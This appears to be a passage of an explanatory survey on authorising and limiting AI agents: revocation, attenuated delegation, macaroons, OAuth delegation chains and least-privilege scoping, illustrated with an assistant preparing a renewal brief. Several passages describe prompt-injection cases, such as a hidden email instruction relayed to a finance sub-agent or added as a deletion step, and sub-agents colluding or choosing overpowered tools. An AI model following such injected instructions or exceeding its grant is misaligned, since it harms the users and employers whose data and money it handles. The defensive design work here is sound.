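By the time Salesloft revoked the tokens, the attacker had already finished with Cloudflare. Revocation could prevent another visit but couldn't recover the support cases. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* argues that the effect of revocation should depend on how far an operation has progressed. For Mara's assistant, that would mean:

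| State of the work | Effect of revoking the grant |
|---|---|
| The assistant hasn't read the letter yet | The database can refuse the read |
| An e-mail is waiting in a queue | The e-mail stops only if the queue checks the grant before sending |
| Another service is processing a request | That service has to cancel it |
| The assistant has copied the contract into its notes | The notes remain until someone deletes them or blocks their use |
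| Acme's contact has received the e-mail | Nothing can take back what the contact has read |

Revocation is particularly awkward when the outcome of a request is unknown. Suppose the assistant has permission to buy one market report for the brief and orders one for $200. The shop doesn't answer within a minute, and Mara then withdraws the grant. The withdrawal prevents a second attempt, but the shop may have filled the first order.

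The assistant's software should record the request, its identifier and the version of the grant that authorised it, then ask the shop what happened. Until the shop confirms that the order failed, the software should count the $200 as possibly spent. If it returned the money to a shared budget too early, another agent could buy a second report. If the shop recognises repeated orders, the assistant could try again without creating a duplicate, but it might still not learn whether the first order went through.

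### Long tasks and repeated approvals

Some tasks need access for weeks. Suppose Mara asks the assistant to spend three weeks watching for new letters from Acme and to update the brief when one arrives. If it needed her approval every hour, she would get 504 requests, and the work would stop whenever she was asleep. She might start approving requests without reading them. A single approval for three weeks avoids these problems, but a thief who stole the refresh token on the first day could use it for the rest of the three weeks.

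The choice is less stark if the system renews tokens and approvals separately. It can then issue a new access token every hour without involving Mara. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* suggests reusing an approval while its conditions remain valid, grouping related operations into one request, and asking the user again mainly when the agent needs more access or it is unclear whether the grant covers an action.

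For the three-week task, the authorization server could check before each renewal that Mara still manages Acme's account. The database could allow 20 reads a day, limited to Acme's contract and letters. The assistant would ask Mara again only if it needed more access, such as permission to read invoices or write to Acme. A thief could still read the letters until someone noticed the theft, but couldn't export the customer database or send e-mails. That seems a reasonable risk for a renewal brief.

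It would be a poor trade-off for payments or the margin notes, where one misuse could do more harm than many interruptions. For processes that need stronger assurance, Galluzzo and Regenscheid allow organisations to omit refresh tokens and make the user sign in again when access expires. If that happened at 2 a.m., an assistant would have to save its work and wait for Mara to sign in.

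## Limits on further delegation

When Mara's assistant has written the brief, it passes the text to the formatter. The safest way to do this gives the formatter no credential at all:

1. The assistant sends the formatter the text and a description of the layout.
2. The formatter returns a finished document.
3. The assistant treats that document as untrusted, in case it contains instructions.

The formatter can't open the Acme record, but it has to be permitted to receive the brief because it could still leak it.

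Some sub-agents need access of their own. Suppose Mara also wants the formatter to check every quotation in the brief against the contract. If the assistant handed over its own token, the formatter could read the letters too, and the database would log the formatter's reads as the assistant's. The formatter should instead get a child grant, a separate grant derived from the assistant's own (the parent grant).

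A user's limits can easily get lost when one agent delegates to another. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes the instruction to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user allowed only reading, and the payment service accepts the sub-agent's valid credential.

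### The subset test

Attenuation is the rule that a child grant may narrow its parent but never widen it. If A(G) is the set of actions that a grant G permits, then

A(child) ⊆ A(parent)

Progent applies the same test to new rules. For a grant with six limits, a system can compare them one at a time. Suppose Mara lets the assistant delegate its access once, and it proposes one of two child grants for the formatter:

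| Limit | Parent grant | Permitted child | Refused child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Renewal brief | Renewal brief | Renewal brief |
| Resource | Acme's contract and letters | Acme's contract | Acme's contract |
| Operation | Read | Read | Read |
| Audience | Customer database; results to Mara and her agents | Customer database; results to the assistant | Customer database; results to the assistant |
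| End | Friday, 17:00 | Thursday, 12:00 | Monday, 09:00 |
| Further delegation | One more step | None | None |

The child delegation is refused only because it ends on Monday, after its parent expires. It covers less of the record than its parent, but that doesn't make up for the extra time. If it were allowed, the formatter could still read the contract on Saturday, when the assistant no longer could.

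Dates and lists are easy to compare, but other limits need an agreed ordering. A program can't tell from the words alone whether "annotate" is part of "write", or whether "Renewal meeting" is part of "Account service". The purpose tree provides this ordering for purposes, but operations need one too.

A child grant that exactly copies the parent's resources, operations and dates would pass the test, so passing doesn't mean the grant is narrow. The test also assumes that Mara was entitled to delegate the parent grant.

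### No control, a yes-or-no flag or a maximum depth

Designers working on SPKI (Simple Public Key Infrastructure) argued about the last row of that table in the 1990s. An SPKI certificate gives a permission directly to a cryptographic key, and the key's holder can issue a further certificate without involving the owner of the resource. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, 1999) gives the example of a firewall that protects US military computers. Its access list needs only one entry, for the Secretary of Defense. The Secretary delegates to subordinates, who delegate to theirs, until someone far down the chain has permission to use one protocol but not to pass that permission on.

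The working group split into three camps over how a certificate should control this:

- **No control.** Someone who may not delegate can still lend out a private key, or run a service that signs requests for somebody else. A ban would therefore fail, and might encourage bad security habits.
- **A yes-or-no flag.** The US Commerce Department might let manufacturers declare cryptographic software exportable, but only after signing an agreement with each one. It would need certificates that the manufacturers couldn't pass on.
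- **A maximum depth.** A number in the certificate would limit how many further steps the permission could travel, and so how far it could spread.

The group chose the flag. It accepted the logic of the argument for no control, but assumed that most people would value their keys too much to lend them, or would keep them in hardware that prevents copying. The original design set a maximum depth, but the group rejected it because nobody could predict the right number, since even a temporary key for a laptop adds a step. A maximum depth also doesn't limit how many others each holder may delegate to.

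The argument against any control on further delegation is that an agent can get around it, much as Mara could copy the record by hand. Even if the formatter can't delegate its access to the contract, it could send the text to another agent, so a ban on further delegation also needs a limit on who can receive the text.

SPKI's flag has another gap. If one certificate gives permissions A₁ for the period V₁, and its holder issues a second with A₂ and V₂, the chain gives

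A₁ ∩ A₂ during V₁ ∩ V₂

provided the first certificate allows delegation. This trims an excessive child grant instead of refusing it, so the formatter's access until Monday would simply end on Friday. But the flag on the combined result comes from the second certificate. If Mara lets the assistant delegate, the assistant can let the formatter delegate, and so on without end. She can't use the flag to allow the formatter but nobody after it. A maximum depth of one would do that.

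A depth limit caps the length of a delegation chain, which keeps the chain short enough to trace and stops agents from creating sub-agents of sub-agents indefinitely. It does little to limit the number of sub-agents. If every agent may delegate to ten others, a depth of one allows 10 sub-agents, a depth of two allows 110 and a depth of three allows 1,110. Each could pass the subset test, and the depth limit wouldn't restrict how many records they read or how much money they spent in total.

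### How macaroons add restrictions

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential, called a macaroon, that its holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued it. A macaroon relies on a keyed hash, HMAC(k, m), which turns a secret key k and a message m into a short code. Anyone with the key can recompute the code, but nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the key.

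If the customer database issued macaroons, the formatter could get its access as follows:

1. The database picks a random identifier N and uses its secret key K to compute s₀ = HMAC(K, N).
2. It adds a restriction c₁, "Acme's contract and letters only", using the previous code as the key: s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁). It gives the assistant N, c₁ and s₁.
3. The assistant adds its own restriction c₂, "contract only", in the same way: s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂). It gives the formatter N, c₁, c₂ and s₂.
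4. The formatter sends all four with its request. The database starts from K, recomputes the three codes and compares the last with s₂. If they match, the list of restrictions is intact, and the database checks that the request satisfies both.

The formatter can add a third restriction, such as "before noon", because it can use s₂ as the key. To remove c₂, it would have to present s₁, which it never received and can't compute from s₂.

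Macaroons satisfy the subset test without anyone comparing two grants. The database requires every restriction to hold, so adding another can't expand what the macaroon permits. If the formatter added "all sections", c₂ would still limit it to the contract.

A restriction can also require proof from another service. For example, the assistant could require the formatter to present recent confirmation from a revocation service that the grant has not been revoked.

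But the assistant doesn't have to narrow the permissions it passes on. It could give the formatter s₁, which would let the formatter do everything the assistant can, because a macaroon works for anyone who holds it unless a restriction prevents that. The restrictions also don't identify who added them. Only the database can verify the macaroon, because verification requires K. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge this last drawback and outline a version that uses public keys.

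### What nested actors record

OAuth's token exchange standard, RFC 8693, can name several agents in one token by placing one "act" field inside another. The formatter's token might contain:

```json
{
  "sub": "mara",
  "act": {
    "sub": "formatter",
    "act": { "sub": "renewal-assistant" }
  },
  "scope": "acme.contract.read"
}
```

The outer "act" field names the formatter, which is making the request, and the inner one names the assistant, which delegated to the formatter. Mara remains the subject.

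The token lists three names but only one scope, which describes what the token permits now. It doesn't record that Mara also gave the assistant the letters, or that the assistant withheld them from the formatter. If the scope had wrongly included the margin notes, the token would list the same names whether the assistant had asked for too much or the authorization server had made a mistake. The server also fills in these fields itself, without separate proof that each agent agreed to delegate.

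### Three proposals from 2026

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, propose adding a "delegation_chain" field beside "act". Its authors work at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta. The field holds one record for each time an agent delegates to another. With shortened names, and without the time and some optional fields, the assistant's record might be:

```json
{
  "delegator_id": "renewal-assistant",
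  "delegatee_id": "formatter",
  "scope": "acme.contract.read",
  "delegator_signature": "...",
  "as_signature": "..."
}
```

Before issuing the formatter's token, the authorization server checks that the assistant's token is valid and allows delegation, that the formatter's scope is a subset of the assistant's, and that the formatter is genuine. It can also ask Mara to approve a sub-agent she hasn't used before. The server must sign the record. The draft recommends that the assistant sign it too, so that the assistant can't later deny the delegation and a compromised server can't invent one.

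However, the scope in each record is optional. The shortest record the draft allows has the two names, a time, a brief description and the server's signature. The database is supposed to verify that every token's scope fits within the previous token's scope, but it normally receives only the last token. Without the recorded scopes, it would have to trust the authorization server about the earlier steps, as it does with nested "act" fields.

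The draft's sample chain also shows why narrowing requires an agreed way to decide whether one policy is narrower than another. One agent receives a policy that allows only the action "cart_op", then gives another agent a policy that allows "inventory_check" for one item. Read literally, the second policy permits something the first doesn't. The draft leaves the method of comparison to developers and lets a service rely on the server's signature when the policies are too complex to compare.

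Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, describes the Agent Identity Protocol, in which each agent adds a signed block of limits to the token itself. In one example:

1. A user's system issues a token for searching and sending e-mail, with a budget of $5, a maximum depth of three and a life of 30 minutes.
2. The user's main agent appends a block that lets a specialist agent search but not send e-mail, with a budget of $1.
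3. The search service verifies both signatures and evaluates the blocks together. It would reject the token if the second block added a permission.

This resembles a macaroon, but public-key signatures let a service verify a token without being able to forge one. Every block must also include a reason for the delegation. The check only rejects blank reasons, so an agent could write anything there.

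Prakash tried six kinds of attack, such as using a tool the agent hadn't been given or altering a character in the token. AIP rejected all 600 attempts, 100 of each kind. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds but have no rules against delegations that go too deep or give a blank reason, so they missed those. The tests show that the code enforces AIP's own rules, but they are much weaker evidence that it would stop a resourceful attacker, since repeating a fixed attack 100 times adds little. In ten runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP added about 2.4 milliseconds to tasks that took 2.7 seconds.

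Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, keep delegations in a central graph instead of a token. An agent may open a document only if all of these hold at that moment:

- a person has permission to open the document;
- an unbroken chain of delegations leads from that person to the agent;
- the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation to which the document belongs.

Ibrahim and Li prove that their rules give an agent access only if all three conditions hold, and that adding the rules doesn't change what people may do. They don't prove that each delegation is narrower than the last, and they leave the ordering of scopes to the organisation that uses the system.

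The speed tests used artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. In the largest Drive test, with 1,000 users and about 786,000 relations, the agent rules raised the median check time from 5.3 to 6.8 milliseconds. The average check took 2.2 times as long as it did without the rules, because a minority of checks became much slower. The evaluation did not include attacks.

| | Liu, Zhu and colleagues | Prakash | Ibrahim and Li |
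|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the limits | Token, if the server includes them | Token | Central graph |
| Maximum depth | 5 recommended | 3 by default | Optional |
| Effect of withdrawing a delegation | Depends on short-lived tokens, checks with the server or notifications | Access usually lasts until the token expires, within an hour | Access ends at the next check |
| Standing | First draft, due to expire on December 8, 2026; no reported tests | Open-source code; tests on one computer | Research prototype; proof and speed tests |

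If the formatter runs inside Mara's company, a central graph is attractive because the company can end the formatter's access at once. An outside company's services may be unable to check that graph, so a token that carries its own limits would suit them better.

### Sub-agents that exceed a limit together

The subset test compares each child grant with its parent and ignores the other children. That is how the agent with permission to buy one item ended up with two, after giving a purchase allowance of one to each of two sub-agents. If the parent's limit is B and the children's limits are b₁ to bₙ, the subset test requires only that

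bᵢ ≤ B for each child

whereas keeping within the task's limit requires

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

One solution is to divide the limit when delegating. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of many agents, a child agent's budget can't exceed what remains of its parent's. Suppose Mara allows the assistant $500 for market reports, and it gives one research agent $300. It can then give a second agent at most the remaining $200. Each agent can spend its share without consulting the others. But if the first agent spends only $50, its other $250 goes unused, and the second agent still can't afford a $250 report. Permission to make a single purchase can't be divided, so the assistant would have to decide in advance which agent gets it.

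Shared reservation avoids both problems because the agents draw on a common record as needed. In the reports example, the agents could reserve $50 and $250 and leave $200 for later. However, every purchase then depends on a record that all the agents can reach. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes keeping such totals outside the agents' control for a whole session. Its six ceilings, which include delegation depth, irreversible effects and computing cost, can only decrease along the chain.

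AIP does neither. A budget in an AIP token is a ceiling for that token, and the service doesn't track spending. Two $3 tokens from a $5 parent would both be valid, and an agent could use one of them for several purchases. Prakash leaves tracking the total to the software that runs the agents.

Macaroons make it simple to enforce a limit at a single service. Every macaroon derived from the assistant's keeps the identifier N, so the database could keep one count for N and allow the assistant and all its sub-agents a combined total of 20 reads. A limit that covers two shops would still require a record shared between them.

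Permissions, like quantities, can add up across sub-agents. If one sub-agent may read the margin notes and another may e-mail Acme, the first can send the notes to the second, which can then e-mail them to Acme. AIP doesn't prevent such collusion, but labels that travel with the data could.

### Withdrawing one delegation from a branching chain

Suppose the formatter also works for a second assistant, which writes quarterly reports. Both assistants let it read the company's library of document templates, and it lets a chart-making agent read them too:

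```
Company -> Renewal assistant -> Formatter -> Chart-maker
Company -> Report assistant  -> Formatter -> Chart-maker
```

When Mara's brief is done, the renewal assistant withdraws its delegation to the formatter. If the system then cut off everything below that point, it would stop the formatter and the chart-maker while the quarterly report still needed them.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define exactly which agents should lose access. Let G be the graph of delegations, R the set that someone withdraws, and reach(G) the agents connected by at least one unbroken chain to an original source of authority. Then

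lost(R) = reach(G) − reach(G without R)

If only the renewal assistant withdraws, the formatter and the chart-maker keep access because both still have a chain through the report assistant. They lose access if both assistants withdraw.

The system has to calculate the combined effect of simultaneous withdrawals. Either of these two withdrawals alone would cut off nobody, so a system that calculated each one separately and then combined the results would leave both agents with access. In tests on randomly generated graphs, this shortcut failed to cut off at least one agent that should have lost access in about 21% of cases.

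Boundaries between companies cause the same kind of failure. If another company ran the chart-maker, Mara's employer might cut off the formatter in its own systems but leave the chart-maker working. VERA addresses this with signed records of delegations and withdrawals, which each company can check for itself.

Liu, Yu and Jiang tested VERA on 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, and ran each 20 times. In 320 withdrawals where a shared agent still had another chain of authority, VERA kept the agent working every time, whereas the alternative of cutting off everything below the withdrawal stopped it every time. These scores are less impressive because the researchers used VERA's own definition as the correct answer. They also extracted 47 workflow graphs from 28 LangGraph applications by other developers, and 31 of the graphs had a step that followed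 from more than one other step. This suggests that branches often rejoin in real software, but the graphs show the order of work, not who gave authority to whom.

The calculation has to be done separately for each permission. If the renewal assistant had also let the formatter read Acme's contract, the formatter should lose access to the contract but keep access to the templates. Separate tokens can achieve this. In the draft by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, withdrawing a delegation invalidates the tokens derived from it, so the formatter could lose its token for the renewal and keep the one for the report. However, the draft covers only chains without branches and leaves converging chains to later work.

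VERA's rule also assumes that one surviving chain is enough. If the company required both Mara and the finance department to approve the formatter's access to a file, a withdrawal by either should end that access, but the formula would wrongly let it continue. VERA also does not notify the services that need to know about a withdrawal.

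## Who decides the scope of a delegation

Checking a sub-agent's grant against its parent works only if somebody has written the parent grant. Mara hasn't. She has typed "Prepare the Acme renewal brief by Friday", which leaves most of the six limits open:

| Limit | In Mara's request | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A renewal brief | Whether notes for the renewal meeting count |
| Resource | Acme | Which parts of the record, and whether her mailbox counts too |
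| Operation | "Prepare" | Whether the assistant may save drafts or only read |
| Audience | Nothing | Who may receive the brief, and which services may process it |
| Duration | Friday | Whether access ends then or when she accepts the brief |
| Further delegation | Nothing | Whether a formatter may see the text |

Turning the sentence into a grant takes several steps:

1. Match "Acme" to one record.
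2. List the actions the brief requires, such as reading the contract.
3. Find permissions that allow those actions.
4. Remove anything that Mara can't delegate, that exceeds the assistant's ceiling or that company policy forbids.
5. Add the recipients, the end date and the rule on further delegation.
6. Get approval from someone with the authority to give it, and record the approved version.

The third step looks mechanical, but it often has no single right answer. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, studied the permission lists that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. Xu calls a grant minimal if no other grant that is enough for the task allows only part of what it allows. About 30% to 33% of tasks built from Microsoft's list, and 3% of those built from Google's, had two or more minimal grants, each allowing something the others didn't. To read a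 project's details in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, an agent could hold either of these:

- a BigQuery permission that covers 286 operations in 10 services, of which 144 change something;
- a read-only permission that covers 565 operations in 27 services, of which Xu's method still counts 61 as changing something.

Which is smaller depends on whether a company worries more about what the agent can reach or what it can change. The tasks came from the structure of the lists, not from real users' requests, so the percentages don't show how often an agent faces this choice.

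### Four possible authors

Mara could set the limits herself at a consent screen. She knows what she wants the brief for, but the screen usually shows only a broad scope such as "customer.read". She also may not know all of her employer's rules for Acme's data. South recommends that companies manage consent centrally, so that employees don't have to approve every tool an agent might use.

The organisation can write a policy for each agent's role. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises giving an agent only the tools it needs for its defined tasks and having a person review high-risk changes. But a role covers many tasks, so its policy is too broad for any one of them. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that caps an agent's payments at $500. If the user tells the agent to pay $100, the cap doesn't authorise it to pay $499.

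A template sets the limits for a type of task. Someone at Mara's company could decide once that a renewal brief needs read access to one customer's contract and letters, and Mara would supply only the customer's name. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tests agents under a similar arrangement, in which a reviewed file lists the permitted actions and resources for each task and the model can't add to it. OpenFGA, an open-source authorization system, can treat the task as a principal with its own permissions. The application then checks that both Mara and the task have access. Templates suit recurring work, but there won't be one for a new kind of question.

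A language model can write limits for a request nobody foresaw, but it may get them wrong. The organisation can contain those mistakes by keeping control of the outer limits. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* combines a ceiling for each role, a classifier that judges the task, and a list of forbidden combinations of permissions. In the intersection rule, the organisation would write C and P, and the model would propose only G. A bad proposal could then grant unneeded permissions within the ceiling but not go beyond it.

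### Matching a request to permissions

El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, have the authorization server compare the agent's requests with the user's words:

1. Mara sends her request through a proxy that the server trusts. The proxy passes the original wording to both the server and the assistant.
2. The assistant asks for scopes through the same proxy.
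3. For each scope, the server looks up the name and description of the matching tool and asks a language model whether the tool suits the task.
4. The server issues a token containing only the scopes that pass.

The model judges what the assistant asks for, so it can't supply a scope the assistant forgot.

The researchers collected tools from 12 MCP servers. GPT-4o wrote 1,056 tasks for each of three levels of difficulty, needing one, two or three tools, and also served as the judge. They tested it on some of these tasks and on others from Toucan, a public dataset. The last column below follows from the accuracy and recall they published, since the test had equal numbers of right and wrong requests:

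| Tasks | Needed tools refused | Unneeded tools approved |
|---|---|---|
| One tool | 1% | About 7% |
| Two tools | 18% | About 10% |
| Three tools | 43% | About 13% |
| Three tools, Toucan | 14% | About 22% |

A task can fail if the judge refuses any one of the tools it needs. By this stricter measure, the failure rate reached 78% on the researchers' own three-tool tasks. The judge refused fewer needed tools on Toucan's tasks, probably because those tasks often list their actions explicitly.

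The wrong approvals matter more for security, because a compromised agent can keep requesting tools. If each unneeded tool had an independent 13% chance of approval, an agent that requested ten would get at least one about 75% of the time. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one would probably make fewer mistakes of both kinds.

### Calculating permissions from a plan

A system can avoid guessing from the request's wording if the agent first lists the calls it intends to make. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, turn that list into permissions with ordinary mathematics:

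1. MiniScope reads each service's published list of which operations each permission allows, and ranks a permission as broader if it allows everything another does and more.
2. The agent submits its plan as a set of calls.
3. A solver finds the cheapest set of permissions that covers every call.
4. If the user hasn't already granted them, MiniScope asks her to allow them once, for this session or always, or to refuse.
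5. MiniScope checks each call against the granted permissions and attaches the user's credentials itself, so the agent never holds them.

The solver minimises

Σ cost(v) · x(v)

where x(v) is 1 if it selects permission v and 0 otherwise, and cost(v) is the number of operations that v allows. Picking the narrowest permission for each call separately can give a worse answer, because permissions overlap. In Google Calendar, more than one branch of the hierarchy can authorise 24 of the 37 operations.

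Zhu and colleagues compared the solver with five language models on about 2,600 invented requests involving ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. The models saw the plan and the full list of permissions. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the solver's answer 70% to 83% of the time, while two open models, Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-70B, matched it 20% to 34% of the time. The three stronger models rarely chose too few permissions, except when a request needed several calls to Outlook or its calendar. They usually erred by choosing too many, and on average their permissions allowed 3% to 49% more operations than the solver's, depending on the model and the kind of request. The solver's own answers were the standard, so this comparison could not reveal its errors.

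Newer models do better on an easier version of the problem. For each of 285 Microsoft tasks, Xu asked six frontier models to choose among sufficient grants. They picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but the one allowing the fewest operations in only 74.1%. In 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk and better on at least one. MiniScope's solver would choose consistently, but it only counts operations, so for the BigQuery task it would pick the permission that can change more data. Xu therefore recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

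The solver can also check existing products. As of December 2025, ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 operations, although its tools needed only 32. Its interface advertised read-only features, but the permissions allowed the connector to change and delete e-mails.

MiniScope's weakness is that it finds the least access needed for whatever plan the agent submits. Suppose an e-mail tells the agent to delete the message after replying, and the agent adds this step to its plan. MiniScope will correctly calculate that the plan needs permission to delete, then rely on the user to notice that she never asked for the deletion.

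### Why the policy writer must not read untrusted content

A policy writer has to work without reading outside material, as does the model that writes Progent's first rules. If the policy writer read an instruction hidden in one of Acme's letters, the enforcement point might correctly apply a rule that an attacker had in effect written.

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, prevent this in Conseca, a Google research system:

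1. The developer decides which information to trust, such as the user's name, the date and the names of her folders.
2. A language model sees only this information, the user's request and the tools' documentation. It writes a rule for each tool with a reason that a person can read.
3. The agent itself may read anything, including letters from strangers.
4. Ordinary code compares each proposed action with the rules. If it refuses one, it returns the reason so the agent can try something else.

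For a task about answering urgent work e-mails, one sample policy amounts to:

```
send_email:   allow if the sender is Alice,
              the recipient is at work.com
              and the subject contains "urgent"
delete_email: refuse
```

This is narrow, but also a little clumsy. It would block a reply with the subject "Server down".

Tsai and Bagdasarian ran 20 office tasks five times each, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the agent's model. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed 12.2 under a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none under one that forbade every change. To test for excess permission, they planted an e-mail asking the agent to forward messages about security flaws. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent e-mails. One planted e-mail and 20 handmade tasks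 are too few to estimate an error rate.

Withholding untrusted content also limits how well the rules can fit the task. If Mara tells the assistant to do whatever her manager's latest e-mail asks, a policy writer that can't read the e-mail has to guess which permissions the task needs. Trusting more information makes the rules more accurate but gives attackers more places to hide an instruction, and even an e-mail address can contain one. CapScope, a system for coding agents in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), similarly predicts the maximum permissions for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available.

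### Authorising exact actions

For some tasks, the request can determine the action itself. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues built PAuth so that each service works out which calls are implied by a user's request, such as "If my Citi card balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account."

1. The user signs the request, and a proxy sends it to both banks.
2. At each bank, a language model translates the request into a short program. This model can't read outside data.
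3. Ordinary code extracts from the program the call that the bank should expect. Chase expects a transfer to the Citi card of a quarter of its balance, if the balance is over $1,000.
4. Citi reports a balance of $1,200 in a signed "envelope", which records the figure and where it came from.
5. Chase verifies the signature, calculates $300 and accepts a transfer of exactly that amount to the Citi card. If the agent tries to send $301 or pay someone else, Chase asks the user.

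The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, Slack, travel, office work and shopping, mostly with GPT-4.1. They also made 634 calls that departed from the tasks, for example by changing the recipient of a payment. PAuth stopped all 634. It allowed all 100 tasks without further questions when the wording gave every detail, but only 71 when the researchers kept the benchmark's original wording. The original wording of the other 29 left out a detail, such as which Slack channels were "necessary".

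Those 29 are a better guide to ordinary requests than the perfect score. PAuth would also help less with Mara's brief than with a payment. It treats anything a language model composes as unpredictable, so she would have to approve every e-mail containing text the assistant had written. Each service also has to see the request, so an outside mail provider would learn that Mara was preparing Acme's renewal.

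### Two plans for the same brief

The least access for a plan may still be far more than the task needs. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* compares two ways to write a report, which in Mara's case might be:

- The assistant reads Acme's contract and letters and summarises them with a model on the company's servers.
- The assistant exports every customer's record to an outside analytics service and asks it how Acme compares.

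Suppose both produce a good enough brief. MiniScope could remove every unnecessary permission from the second plan and still let the assistant export the whole database, because that plan requires it. The survey therefore wants an agent to look for a plan π such that

π ∈ Π_q(g) and A(π) ⊆ G

where Π_q(g) is the set of plans that achieve goal g to at least quality q, A(π) is the set of permissions plan π needs, and G is what the user has already granted. If several plans qualify, the agent should weigh how much each one accesses and discloses, what it costs and how much effort it asks of the user. If none does, it can request a narrow addition, offer a more modest result or ask what the user meant.

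Agents don't reliably do this unprompted. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. The paper proposes telling the planning model how much permission each tool requires. That should help a well-behaved agent, but a compromised one could ignore the information, so the grant still has to exclude the export.

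### How people respond to approval requests

South warns that users will face thousands of authorization requests as agents multiply and will start approving them by reflex. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues expect users to turn on automatic approval. In their benchmark, 44 of the 100 tasks needed at least three calls, and 26 needed at least five. Many of the values to check were intermediate results the user had never seen.

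This is plausible, but none of these systems was tested with real users. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests and found that MiniScope would ask for confirmation on 18% to 60% of them, depending on the simulated user's habits. A simulated user that decided case by case got a quarter as many prompts from MiniScope as from a system that asked about each operation separately. These figures don't measure whether a person would read the prompts. Tsai and Bagdasarian hypothesize that policies like Conseca's will reduce fatigue.

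A high approval rate wouldn't prove that people are careless, because most requests may be legitimate. A useful experiment would include requests that people ought to refuse and measure how many they approve.

Software could instead predict what a user would permit and prompt her only when the prediction is uncertain. The survey describes one system that learns people's data-sharing preferences from context. Another, Janus, applies the user's standing rules first and sends the remaining calls to an assistant that can consult her. Zhu and colleagues see prediction as a way to reduce prompts but warn that the models are still unreliable. If Mara habitually approves every request, even a system that predicts her decisions perfectly will reproduce that bad habit.

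### Approving each action or granting access in stages

Having a person approve every action is the most flexible safeguard if they read each request, because they can spot problems that the rules don't cover. It makes sense for rare actions that are hard to undo, such as a large payment. If Mara had to approve 20 reads of Acme's letters, she would mostly learn to click "Allow" without reading the requests.

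Granting broad permissions in advance avoids interrupting the user, but the grant has to cover every route the assistant might take. Most tasks therefore leave some permissions unused, and an injected instruction could exploit them. South sees a conflict between authorising flexible agents in advance and limiting them to least privilege.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* suggests granting permissions in stages. The assistant starts with a small grant that allows limited exploration, such as listing the sections of Acme's record, and asks for more only if it can't find a plan that fits within that grant.

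Many small grants could add up to more access than a single well-planned one. Xu tested this on 23,448 invented workflows using Google's services. An agent that always took the narrowest permission for its next step ended up with the smallest possible grant for the whole workflow in 98.8% to 99.5% of cases. Google divides its permissions finely, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

A more serious problem is that an injected instruction may have caused a later request. The approval screen should therefore show the exact new permission, computed by ordinary code, as well as the assistant's explanation. With that safeguard, granting permissions in stages seems best for open-ended work like Mara's brief. An advance grant is still better for a fixed routine, such as the nightly check for expiring contracts, where the company knows every step beforehand and nobody is awake to answer questions.

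### What only the organisation can decide

Mara can choose among recipients her employer already allows. If she asks the assistant to write to "Acme's contact", a trusted company directory can supply the name. But if a letter in the record asks for a copy to go to Bob, an outside consultant, the assistant needs a new permission to send it. The letter is evidence that Acme wants Bob to have the brief, but its author has no authority over who receives the employer's data. Mara also lacks that authority unless her employer has given it to her, because the employer is responsible for the disclosure under its contracts and privacy law.

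For the same reason, the employer has to decide whether an outside vendor's model may process the record, whether to raise the limit on the assistant's permissions, and who may approve exceptions. The employer also has to decide which information a policy writer may trust, since a mistake there could affect every user's grants.

The choice of permission can determine whether the organisation has to consent. Microsoft marks some permissions as requiring an administrator's consent. Xu found 148 pairs of competing minimal grants for work accounts in which only one needed that consent. An agent left to choose between them could avoid seeking the administrator's consent without breaking any rule.

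## Checking every limit at the moment of action

Once Mara and her employer have settled the limits, some component has to compare each action with all of them. Her complete grant for the renewal brief fits in one short record. It assumes that her employer now lets the assistant e-mail colleagues, but still not customers:

```
grant:       acme-renewal-0417
from:        mara
to:          renewal-assistant
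purpose:     Acme's current renewal brief
resource:    Acme's contract and letters, and the brief made from them
operation:   read the contract and letters; write and send the brief
audience:    credentials: customer database, mail service (one token each)
             data: Mara, her account team, the formatter
duration:    until Mara accepts or cancels the brief, or Friday at 17:00
delegation:  the formatter may receive the brief's text and return it
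```

Five requests then get these decisions:

| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads Acme's contract and letters | Allow | The request is within all six limits |
| The assistant e-mails the margin notes to Acme's contact | Refuse | The grant covers neither the notes nor this recipient |
| The assistant passes the draft to the formatter | Allow | The formatter may receive the text, and it gets no access to the record |
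| The formatter posts the draft to an outside web address | Refuse | The address isn't a permitted recipient, and the formatter may only return the text |
| The mail service is about to send the brief to the account team on Friday at 09:00, but Mara cancelled the task on Thursday | Refuse | The grant has ended |

The assistant shouldn't have the margin notes, but Mara might have pasted them into the conversation, so the second decision depends on knowing where the e-mail's text came from.

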